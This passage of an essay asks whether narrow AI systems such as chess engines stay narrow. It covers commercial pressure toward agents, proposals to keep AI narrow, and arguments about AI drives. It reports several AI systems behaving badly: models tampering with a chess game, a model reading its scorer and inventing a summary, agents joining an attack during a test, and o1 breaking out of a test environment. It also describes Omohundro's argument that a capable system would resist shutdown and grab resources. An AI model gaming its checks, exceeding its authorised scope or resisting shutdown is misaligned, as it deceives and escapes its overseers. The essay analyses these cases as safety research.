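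These experiments do show that training a broad model on narrow data doesn't narrow its domain. The model can still answer questions on other subjects, and the new training can change those answers in unintended ways. Testing DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and similar systems on mathematics would not reveal any such changes.

### General models that tampered with a chess game

Chess offers a direct comparison between a narrow searcher and a general model. In a 2025 study by Bondarenko and colleagues, some reasoning models told to beat a chess engine sometimes tampered with the game instead of playing normally. Chess engines have played enormous numbers of games without anyone reporting similar behaviour.

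The difference could come from the models' broader training, their larger action space, or both. The models had learned about computers and files as well as chess, so they could work out that changing the game was a way to win. But an engine could not have tampered with the game even if it had known how.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues address part of this problem by comparing models with different training on the same tasks. They gave each model eight chances to score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, a model had to summarise several articles, but one article's file was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the answers' format, and invented a summary of the missing article.

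The researchers compared four pairs of models, each with an earlier version and a later one given more reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. In every pair, the later version exploited the tasks more often, by 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent on programming tasks and 43 per cent on the others. Much of the extra training involved programming and mathematics, so practice with automatic scoring may have taught the models to look for ways to exploit tasks. Breadth alone doesn't explain the increase, because the earlier versions had already received broad training.

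Greater capability probably contributed as well, since the earlier versions often made too little progress on the complicated tasks to exploit them. Telling models not to exploit a particular feature of a task substantially reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it, which is further evidence that instructions are a less dependable restriction than a fixed list of moves. General agents have also exceeded their authorised scope outside such experiments. In 2026, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills.

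A cleaner experiment on chess would vary the training data and the available actions separately. Researchers could train two language models of the same size and design, one only on records of chess games and the other on internet text as well. Both would then practise against Stockfish, with a reward for winning. Some copies of each model could output only legal moves, while others could also use a few computer commands, including one that changed the saved position.

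The researchers could use the copies limited to legal moves to check whether the two models played chess equally well. In the other copies, they would need to make sure that the chess-only model tried each command occasionally, since it could not learn from a command it never used. If the chess-only model came to tamper as often as the broadly trained model, the larger action space and the reward would be enough to explain the behaviour. If the broadly trained model tampered in its first few games, before it could have learned to through practice, its wider knowledge would be the better explanation.

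## Does commercial pressure widen what AI systems can do?

The general models that tampered with chess games could run computer commands only because people had given them access to a computer. Companies now build this kind of access into their products, and in the argument from narrow systems, their commercial reasons for doing so are one cause of widening. Those reasons can favour a broader system, which does more kinds of task, or a more autonomous one, which acts without waiting for a person. A program that buys and sells shares by itself all day is autonomous, but it can be as narrow as a chess engine.

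### The cost of waiting for people

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern argues that companies will come to prefer agents to tools that only give advice. Gwern gives two separate reasons: agents are worth more because they don't wait for people, and they become more capable because they can choose their own data, computation and tools.

The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one step of a process helps less as the other steps take up more of the total time. In a hypothetical task, an AI system works for an hour and a person then spends six minutes checking the result.

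| AI's working time | Human check | Total | Speed-up from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 6 minutes | 66 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 12 minutes | 2 times |
| 0.6 minutes | 6 minutes | 6.6 minutes | 11 times |

Each time an AI improves, the company using it gains more from dropping human review, even though the review takes no longer than before. Gwern's main example is high-frequency trading, where a firm that involved many people in its decisions would be too slow to make a profit. When something goes wrong at such a firm, as it did at Knight Capital, losses can mount before anyone works out the problem.

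Gwern also describes "advanced chess", in which people compete with the help of engines. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later, engines suggested moves and players picked among them. From about 2007, human mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games, and the human's job shrank largely to preparing openings.

Commercial pressure made chess engines and YouTube's recommender more autonomous without widening the range of things they could do. Chess engines took over decisions from people but still produced the same kind of output. In Gwern's example, YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning, but the new system still only recommended videos.

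The table also leaves out the value of the human check. A company gains by dropping it only if the time saved outweighs the harm from mistakes the person would have caught. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the move to agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

### Agents that choose their own data

Gwern's argument about intelligence would apply even if nobody minded waiting. An agent can always decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool, and better whenever acting helps. This assumes the agent has had enough training to learn when not to act.

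Choosing data is the clearest case of acting to learn. Suppose a system has to find a material's melting point to within about one degree, in a range of 0 to 1,000 degrees. If it receives results for random temperatures, it will need roughly 1,000 before the gaps between them are that small. If it can choose each temperature, ten tests are enough, because it can test the middle of the remaining range, halving it each time. Gwern cites a theoretical result of this kind, in which the number of examples needed falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed error.

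AlphaGo, another of Gwern's examples, first learned to predict human moves, which made it about as good as a professional. It then reached a superhuman level by playing against itself, partly because it could explore positions that never came up in the human games.

These examples support the claim that acting helps a system learn. But the system that tests melting points needs to control only a heater, and AlphaGo explored only the game of Go. Gwern also counts attention, which lets a network concentrate on parts of its input, as a kind of action, but Leela's network uses attention and still outputs only chess moves. Other items on Gwern's list, such as searching the internet or using outside software, do widen what a system can do and learn about. Gwern shows that such abilities can be useful, but not that every task needs them. Gwern also concedes that agents are harder to build and can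 need far more computing power to train.

One reply to Gwern is that AI systems get most of their ability from learning to predict a fixed set of data. Developers used nearly all the computing power behind GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to teach it to predict text, and relatively little to turn it into a chatbot. Agents are useful products, but if that pattern is typical, most of their intelligence comes from a predictor that takes no actions. Developers have since made much more use of reinforcement learning, so the balance has probably shifted. Even if the reply is right, it doesn't favour narrow systems, because the predictor learned from text on almost every subject. It would mean that broad training does more than agency to widen what AI systems can do.

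### Planners or bounded services?

Carlsmith's usefulness argument links commercial demand to breadth more directly. Planning is most valuable in complicated, unfamiliar situations that allow little trial and error, and he thinks much of business, science and politics is like this. To plan well there, a system has to understand what is going on and deal with other people. Even a system that only gives advice might do better if it could plan what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

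Carlsmith also gives reasons why an automated economy might rely on systems other than planners. Specialisation has benefits, as it does for factory workers. Companies might also avoid planners because they are dangerous or might deserve moral concern. If planners are built, he expects them to exist alongside many systems that are nothing like them.

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that agents with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level ability across most kinds of thinking, would offer no compelling value, because a large collection of AI services could do the same work. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's example is language translation, which could become superhuman and remain safe. One service would develop new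 services, so the collection could take on new tasks without any single system pursuing an open-ended goal.

Drexler also argues that people can guide and monitor AI research from outside its central loop. This is a good answer to part of Gwern's economic argument, because a check slows a process only if the process waits for it. In the invented example, the person could review each finished task while the system started the next. The first mistake would get through, but the person could stop the system before it made many more. Letting one mistake through is acceptable for drafts of a report, but much less so for share trades or surgery.

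*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after Drexler's report, objects that he neglected foundation models, which are trained broadly and then adapted to many tasks. The report gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each job. Adapting an existing general model is now often easier. But Drexler argues that developers can limit a system's task without limiting its knowledge. Services could therefore run on general models, although the limits would then depend on instructions or fine-tuning, which constrain a system less reliably than AlphaZero's list of moves does.

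Some customers may also want a system that decides what to do next, which a bounded service does not do. For example, someone who wants a system to earn money with almost no supervision could use a service for each step, but would still have to choose the steps.

Carlsmith describes an automated chief executive whose four narrow parts form a planner when a company connects them. Drexler denies that a system of services is equivalent to a single agent maximising some goal. Both can be right, since the result depends on how people connect the parts. A company could give a person one of the four jobs, such as judging whether a plan is legal. But Carlsmith expects growing pressure to remove people who slow such a system down, and he notes that a person whose decisions don't constrain the system is not a real check on it.

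### Who decided to widen each system?

Commercial pressure widens a product only when customers will pay for breadth or when breadth makes the product cheaper to build. The chess engine Stockfish has faced no demand for breadth. Its volunteers keep a change if it wins more games, and its users want a program that plays chess. The lack of a profit motive doesn't fully explain why it stayed narrow, because Rybka, an engine sold commercially to customers who also wanted chess, was just as narrow.

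DeepMind wanted to build general systems from the beginning, so its move from Go programs to Gemini is weaker evidence than it first appears that commercial pressure draws developers away from narrow systems. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) lists DeepMind among the companies founded specifically to develop AGI, and quotes its mission as "to solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". The MuZero team likewise had uses beyond games in mind. Games were a step towards a goal DeepMind had already chosen, though commercial pressure may have affected how quickly it moved and how much it could spend.

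Drug design fits the commercial explanation better. Isomorphic Labs added predictions of binding strength because drug designers need them, and investors have since put $2.1 billion into the company. The new abilities stayed close to drug designers' work. IsoDDE predicts more about molecules than AlphaFold 2 did, but Isomorphic had no commercial reason to make it write essays or play chess.

Isomorphic also combines its predictors with AI agents. A general agent that needs a protein structure can call a structure predictor, just as it could call Stockfish for a chess move or Lean to check a proof. This is likely to be cheaper and more accurate than training the agent to do everything itself, so commercial demand for general agents can keep narrow systems in use. The combined system can work outside the specialist's domain even though the specialist remains restricted to it.

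Some theorem provers, such as Goedel-Code-Prover, have moved from mathematics to checking software. Commercial demand is a plausible reason, because far more organisations need reliable software than need new theorems. Another is that Lean can already express facts about programs, which makes the move convenient. The provers still write Lean proofs, so the move widened their subject matter more than their range of outputs. The developers of Numina-Lean-Agent aimed for a broader system, but still within formal mathematics.

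In each of these cases, people chose to widen the system or build a broader successor. None of the systems broadened while its developers were trying to keep it narrow. Commercial pressure is therefore much more likely to make developers stop building narrow systems than to make an existing system lose its restriction.

### The demand for agents

AI companies have been open about wanting to sell agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says companies build agents because users want them, investors are excited about them and it makes business sense. It quotes a January 2025 post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Google's chief executive announced a feature that lets users show an agent a task once so that it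 can plan similar ones. Such statements are partly advertising, but they are good evidence of what the companies expect people to buy.

A second explanation, given in the supplement, is that AI systems tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective. One of the supplement's examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix broken tests. But o1 also had broad training and access to software, so the example doesn't show how much of this behavior was due to its capability.

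### A tool economy and an agent economy

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates how much an economy might gain from agents between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people work. In Agent World, AI agents can replace workers and researchers, and their number grows as computing power gets cheaper. Leaving out the changes over time, the model calculates output, Y, as follows:

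Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65

K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, where ω is between 1 and 10. If the agents together did as much work as all the human workers, the labour supply would double and output would rise by 57 per cent with the same capital and technology.

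AI also speeds up research in both worlds, which raises A. In Tool World, it makes each human researcher 10 to 90 per cent more productive, while in Agent World the agents are additional researchers. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

| Scenario | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean size of economy in 2045 (baseline = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
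| Baseline without the added AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, the agent economy ended up 3.55 times as large as the tool economy, but a minority of runs with explosive growth raise this figure. An economy growing at Agent World's median rate for 20 years would be only about 1.65 times as large as one growing at Tool World's. In about 2 per cent of runs, Tool World did better because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

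The advantage comes largely from how Sytsma defined the two worlds, as he acknowledges. Only Agent World can grow much faster than its human workforce allows. The definitions also combine narrowness with human supervision, so Drexler's services, which could automate whole tasks and remain bounded, don't fit properly into either world. The model therefore estimates the value of replacing human labour but provides little evidence about whether the replacements need to be broad. It also assumes that the agents are safe, they can substitute perfectly for workers, and the economy adjusts without disruption.

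One result was that growth improved only slightly when agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, and the largest gains came when agents made up at least 90 per cent. If that is realistic, a country or company that adopted agents cautiously would give up most of the benefit.

Sytsma also estimates that, over the period to 2045, the safety of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output to make up for its lower production, depending on how much society dislikes risk. He considers this a fairly low bar if agents could cause a catastrophe. So even in a model that assumes away the dangers of agents, society might reasonably choose tools. But individual companies decide what to build, and a company that sells agents collects the revenue while other people bear much of the risk.

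### Keeping AI narrow on purpose

Aguirre's proposal would make companies bear more of that risk. He wants governments to prevent the development of AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and to encourage tools instead. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even without proof that they were at fault. They could avoid it by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they could reliably control it. Aguirre gives AlphaGo as an example of a capable but narrow system. A self-driving car is autonomous and narrow, so existing regulation would still apply to it, without the extra liability.

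Aguirre also proposes limits on computing power, backed by an international agreement that would need at least the United States and China. The limits would start at 10²⁷ operations in total for any model's output, and 10²⁰ operations a second while it runs. He thinks governments could enforce the limits because only a few companies make the necessary chips. Most narrow systems would be exempt in practice. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation of GPT-4, which was also below the proposed limit.

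Such a limit would weaken over time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models improved at that rate, after five years a fixed limit would allow systems that would originally have needed almost 100 times as much computation. He therefore expects governments might have to lower or replace the limit. He also endorses a stricter plan, A Narrow Path, which would place all frontier development under a single international body, though he thinks it would take even more political will.

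Aguirre argues that people would lose surprisingly little by building only tools, because physicists and medical researchers already exist and better tools would help them, though he admits that some cures would take longer. He also recognises that a narrow job can require wide knowledge. Driving a car safely enough, for example, requires knowing a great deal about the world. Narrowness doesn't guarantee safety either, and he suggests stricter rules for an expert system in virology, even if it is narrow and passive.

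The hardest part of Aguirre's proposal may be keeping the three properties separate. He warns that pushing any one of them very far tends to increase the others. Chess engines are evidence against this as a general rule, since they became far more capable without becoming more general. His specific concern that a very general and capable system would be easy to make autonomous is better supported. A company could make such a system autonomous by removing the human check, and it would have more reason to do so as the system got faster.

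The same problem affects combinations of narrow systems. Aguirre would allow people to build a general, capable system from simpler parts, as long as they kept control of it. Whether it still qualified as a tool would depend on who made the important day-to-day decisions. An inspector who looked only at the parts would approve all four components of Carlsmith's automated chief executive.

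## How much should the record of narrow systems change anyone's mind?

Chess engines give a reason to doubt Aguirre's warning that a very capable AI system will tend to become more general. The strength of that reason depends on what people who share his worry expected engines to do. If they always expected a chess engine to do nothing but play chess, decades of engines doing only that should hardly change their minds.

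Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, puts this in a formula. For any two hypotheses, A and B:

odds of A over B afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if A is true ÷ chance of the evidence if B is true)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 means strong evidence for A, and a ratio close to 1 means almost no evidence either way.

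### An example with invented numbers

Suppose someone can't decide between three hypotheses. Under "no widening", extra capability alone never widens a system. Under "universal widening", enough capability widens any searcher, even one trained only on a closed game. Under "conditional widening", capability widens a searcher only if its training data contain information about the outside world. The evidence is that nobody has reported a wider world model, or a goal beyond the game, in any chess or Go engine. The percentages below are illustrative.

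| Hypothesis | Belief before | Chance of this record | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No widening | 40% | 98% | 49% |
| Universal widening | 20% | 10% | 3% |
| Conditional widening | 40% | 95% | 48% |

Each figure in the last column is the starting belief multiplied by the chance of the record, then divided by the sum of the three products (0.792). The probability of universal widening drops from 20 per cent to about 3. The other two hypotheses start level and stay almost level, because the likelihood ratio between them is only 1.03. This person's probability that capability can widen a system in at least some conditions falls from 60 per cent to 51.

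The result depends heavily on the 10 per cent in the second row. If universal widening is true, some engine has probably widened already, so the figure is roughly the chance that everyone missed it. People study engine games closely and would probably have noticed a goal that made an engine play worse chess, but they could easily have missed a wider model that rarely affected its moves. According to *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, DeepMind examined AlphaZero's network and found quantities much like those people calculate, such as the balance of material, along with many more that it could not interpret. If the chance of missing a widened engine were 70 per cent, the probability of universal widening would fall only from 20 to 15 per cent.

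Someone could also defend universal widening by saying it begins above a level of capability that no engine has reached. That version predicts the same record as its rivals, so the record can't count against it. But it then no longer applies to any existing engine, and chess may never test it, since no engine can get stronger than perfect play.

### Hofstadter's forecast about chess

Refuting universal widening achieves little if nobody ever believed in it, but the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter came close to believing it. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he predicted that programs might one day beat anyone at chess, but that they would not play only chess. They would be "programs of general intelligence, and they will be just as temperamental as people", and one might turn down a game because it was bored and wanted to talk about poetry. (Printed quotations of the passage differ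 by a word or two, without changing the sense.) His reason was that real intelligence depends on being able to step outside a system and look at it as a whole, and he thought nobody could confine a program that had this ability.

Davis, a computer scientist, calls the forecast "thoroughly disproved" in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. He was slightly early, because he wrote after Kasparov won their first match in 1996 and Deep Blue did not win the rematch until a year later. He points out that Deep Blue had little knowledge even of chess. It could not define checkmate or answer whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

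By 1996, Hofstadter had changed his mind about chess. "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," he said that year in a New York Times article, which The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He compared it to discovering that one can fly without flapping wings. He still thought that music and literature needed something more. In a 2013 profile, excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he dismissed Deep Blue's victory because nobody learned from it how people play chess.

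Hofstadter predicted that great strength at chess requires breadth, which differs slightly from the claim that strength produces breadth. Both imply that the best chess program would be broad. It was narrow, and one narrow champion is enough to refute Hofstadter's claim about chess. Herbert Simon, a Nobel prizewinner who studied human thought, also expected computers to reach the top by a more human route. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. He later said he had not understood that brute force, rather than human-like selectivity, would bring computers level with people.

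Davis thinks Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov won in 1996 by stepping back from the game and working out where Deep Blue was weak. The Go adversaries make this less convincing, because they found KataGo's blind spot through training, and nothing suggests that they stepped back from the game to do it.

### Omohundro's chess robot

Hofstadter imagined a moody chess program, but he did not predict that it would seek money or computing power. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro warned in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, that a chess robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources unless people designed it very carefully. He applied the argument to almost every sufficiently powerful AI system, whether its builders used neural networks, genetic algorithms or theorem provers. The abstract of the paper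 behind the talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), applies the claim to sufficiently advanced systems "of any design".

Taken literally, that might include Stockfish, which has done none of these things. But Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes actions in the world to accomplish a goal. The robot in Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) has a utility function, a score for possible outcomes, that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. It can compare a future in which someone unplugs it and it wins no more games with one in which it keeps playing. It can also work out that money would pay for chess books and tutors. Stockfish can't do either, because its search tree contains only chess positions.

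Omohundro's later wording is also weaker as a forecast. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he says that a system whose goal is to play good chess "should" try to avoid being turned off. This describes what would serve the goal, and a system that cannot work this out will not act on it.

So no prominent writer seems to have predicted that a program able to output only chess moves would seek wider goals. Critics and supporters of Omohundro's kind of argument both had reason to expect the record we have. Among the critics, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from a Dutch research project, argues that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside the set of moves its designers gave it to search, and that leaving that set is "impossible by definition". The post adds that if someone taught chess to a military drone that could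 identify and kill people, nobody should be surprised when it killed its opponent. Among the supporters, a commenter under *Chess bots do not have goals* explains that MIRI expects a superintelligence to be as relentless in the real world as Stockfish is at chess, but doesn't expect Stockfish to become a superintelligence. The staff member's point about small action spaces leads to the same expectation about engines.

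If the Dutch post is right, the engines' record can't be evidence for any hypothesis, because it could only have come out one way. But the post's claims about definitions are too strong. The tic-tac-toe network crashed other people's programs without ever leaving its set of moves.

Some people have taken narrow systems as evidence for alarm. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind trained without human games, became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted this as evidence for his side of a long argument with the economist Robin Hanson about whether one AI system could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world. One objection is that fast progress at Go is weak evidence about progress across tasks as varied as those in the economy. If that objection is persuasive, it equally weakens any reassurance drawn from Go.

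### Systems that dropped off the list

The list of superhuman narrow systems is biased toward systems that stayed narrow, because people stop calling a system narrow when its range grows. Suppose developers build 20 systems, each for one task, and the successors of five of them come to do many tasks. Someone who later collects examples of narrow AI will find only the other 15 and see that none of them widened, although five of the original 20 did.

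GPT-2 shows how this could happen. It had only one training task, so someone listing narrow systems in 2019 could have put it beside AlphaZero. Nobody would list its successors today, because they write software and answer legal questions. Including them would not prove that capability by itself widens systems, because OpenAI increased both the models' capability and the amount of text they learned from. They are therefore poor evidence for choosing between no widening and conditional widening, and the chess record doesn't settle that choice either.

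A fairer count would start with every system built for a single task in a given year, then follow each one and its successors over time. It would also have to record who or what widened a system's range. MuZero and AlphaFold 3 both have a wider range than their predecessors, but in each case DeepMind widened it on purpose.

The systems that stayed on the list also come from unusual domains, where simulators, exact scores or large archives made narrow training enough. In The Spokesman-Review, the philosopher John Searle calls chess mathematically trivial, because both players can see everything and every position has a best move, and contrasts it with football and war. A system that planned military campaigns would have to deal with hidden information and guess at other people's intentions, so it would be hard to make it both strong and as narrow as a chess engine. The record includes no superhuman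 system of this kind, so we can't tell from it whether developers could do this.

### How many separate cases are there?

AlphaZero, AlphaFold and AlphaProof all came from DeepMind, and AlphaProof uses AlphaZero's learning method. Although they work in very different fields, they are therefore not fully independent confirmations that domain restriction is stable. DeepMind chose their inputs and outputs and decided what to publish about them, so a habit of overlooking some kind of evidence could have affected all three.

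Related cases provide less evidence than independent ones. Suppose, to use an invented number, that one clean case of a system staying narrow has a likelihood ratio of 3 against universal widening. Three independent cases would give 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. If AlphaProof's result simply follows from AlphaZero's because they share a method, the ratio is 9. If one common cause explains all three results, the ratio is only 3.

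Even 9 is too high, because only AlphaZero, of the three, is a clear example of a strong searcher with narrow training. AlphaFold barely searches, and AlphaProof began as a language model, so what it had learned was never narrow.

Other chess engines add some evidence. Deep Blue, Rybka and early versions of Stockfish came from different developers and did not use AlphaZero's method. Recent versions of Stockfish are less independent because they learn from Leela, which follows AlphaZero's design. The bigger problem is that all these programs play the same closed game. If they stayed narrow because a chessboard contains almost no information about the world, a hundred more engines would stay narrow for the same reason. They would make us surer about chess but provide very little evidence about systems that learn from richer data.

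### Katja Grace on how strong the pressures are

The conditional hypothesis is also incomplete, because it doesn't specify how strongly capable systems with broad data will tend to widen. Grace (2022) raises a similar problem about goals in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She examines the argument that advanced AI will become goal-directed because goal-directed systems are useful, because training tends to produce them, or because systems with inconsistent preferences have a reason to make themselves consistent.

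Grace first doubts that these pressures favour the dangerous kind of goal-directedness, which resembles utility maximisation, or always choosing whatever scores best. She thinks they may favour a much milder kind. No physical system can maximise utility perfectly, because the calculations are too large, so real systems fall on a spectrum. It has an ordinary thermostat at one end and, near the other, a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire. Grace thinks many useful systems may fall well short of that extreme. She calls these weak pseudo-agents, and they make some outcome more likely without searching for strange new ways to achieve it. For example, a huge set of if-then rules could tidy a house reliably and have no tendency to become more goal-directed.

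Companies might prefer milder systems if maximisers tend to cause damage whenever their instructions are slightly wrong. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

Grace also doubts that systems trying to become more consistent will always succeed. A system might prefer apples to bananas, like bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. These preferences form a circle. If the system notices a problem with oranges and decides to value them the same as pears, it still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples. Grace suspects that most such corrections would help, but says she doesn't know.

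She also questions whether the pressures toward goal-directedness are strong enough to lead to disaster. Each pressure has some finite strength, and disaster requires some particular amount of goal-directedness. Without estimates of both, nobody can say whether the pressures will be enough, or how soon. She describes a possible world in which demand is mostly for systems that transform an input in a known way, and firms that want to avoid building agents can easily do so. That picture of demand now looks less plausible, since AI companies have put a great deal of effort into selling agents, but firms that want to avoid building them may still find it easy.

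Chess engines are hard to place on Grace's spectrum from weak pseudo-agents to maximisers, though she allows that one dimension may not be enough. Stockfish is nothing like a weak pseudo-agent when it plays chess, because it constantly finds strange new ways to win, but it pursues nothing outside the game. A system can evidently be close to a maximiser in one domain and inert everywhere else, so how strongly it pursues a goal within a task is a poor guide to how far that pursuit extends beyond it.

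The best reply to Grace defines a system as goal-directed if it achieves some objective fairly reliably, whatever goes on inside it. The danger then depends on how hard the objective is. A weak pseudo-agent can drive a car across town. But a system that reliably achieves something all of humanity currently can't must, almost by definition, find new ways of doing it, and many of those ways will include acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes objectives harder over time. For example, it is harder to win an election with clever advertising when the opponent's advertising is equally clever. On this view, people will keep asking for harder things until some of the methods become dangerous, whether or not anything pushes the systems towards consistency.

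This is a good reply, but AlphaFold shows that it needs a restriction. AlphaFold did something that all of humanity could not, using a new method that required only the resources and people its developers supplied. Playing chess at Stockfish's level is also beyond any human. Difficult objectives seem to require resources and influence when they involve changing something in the world, particularly if other people are trying to prevent the change. The reply is still strong when restricted to these objectives, but nobody has ever given a chess engine an objective of this kind.
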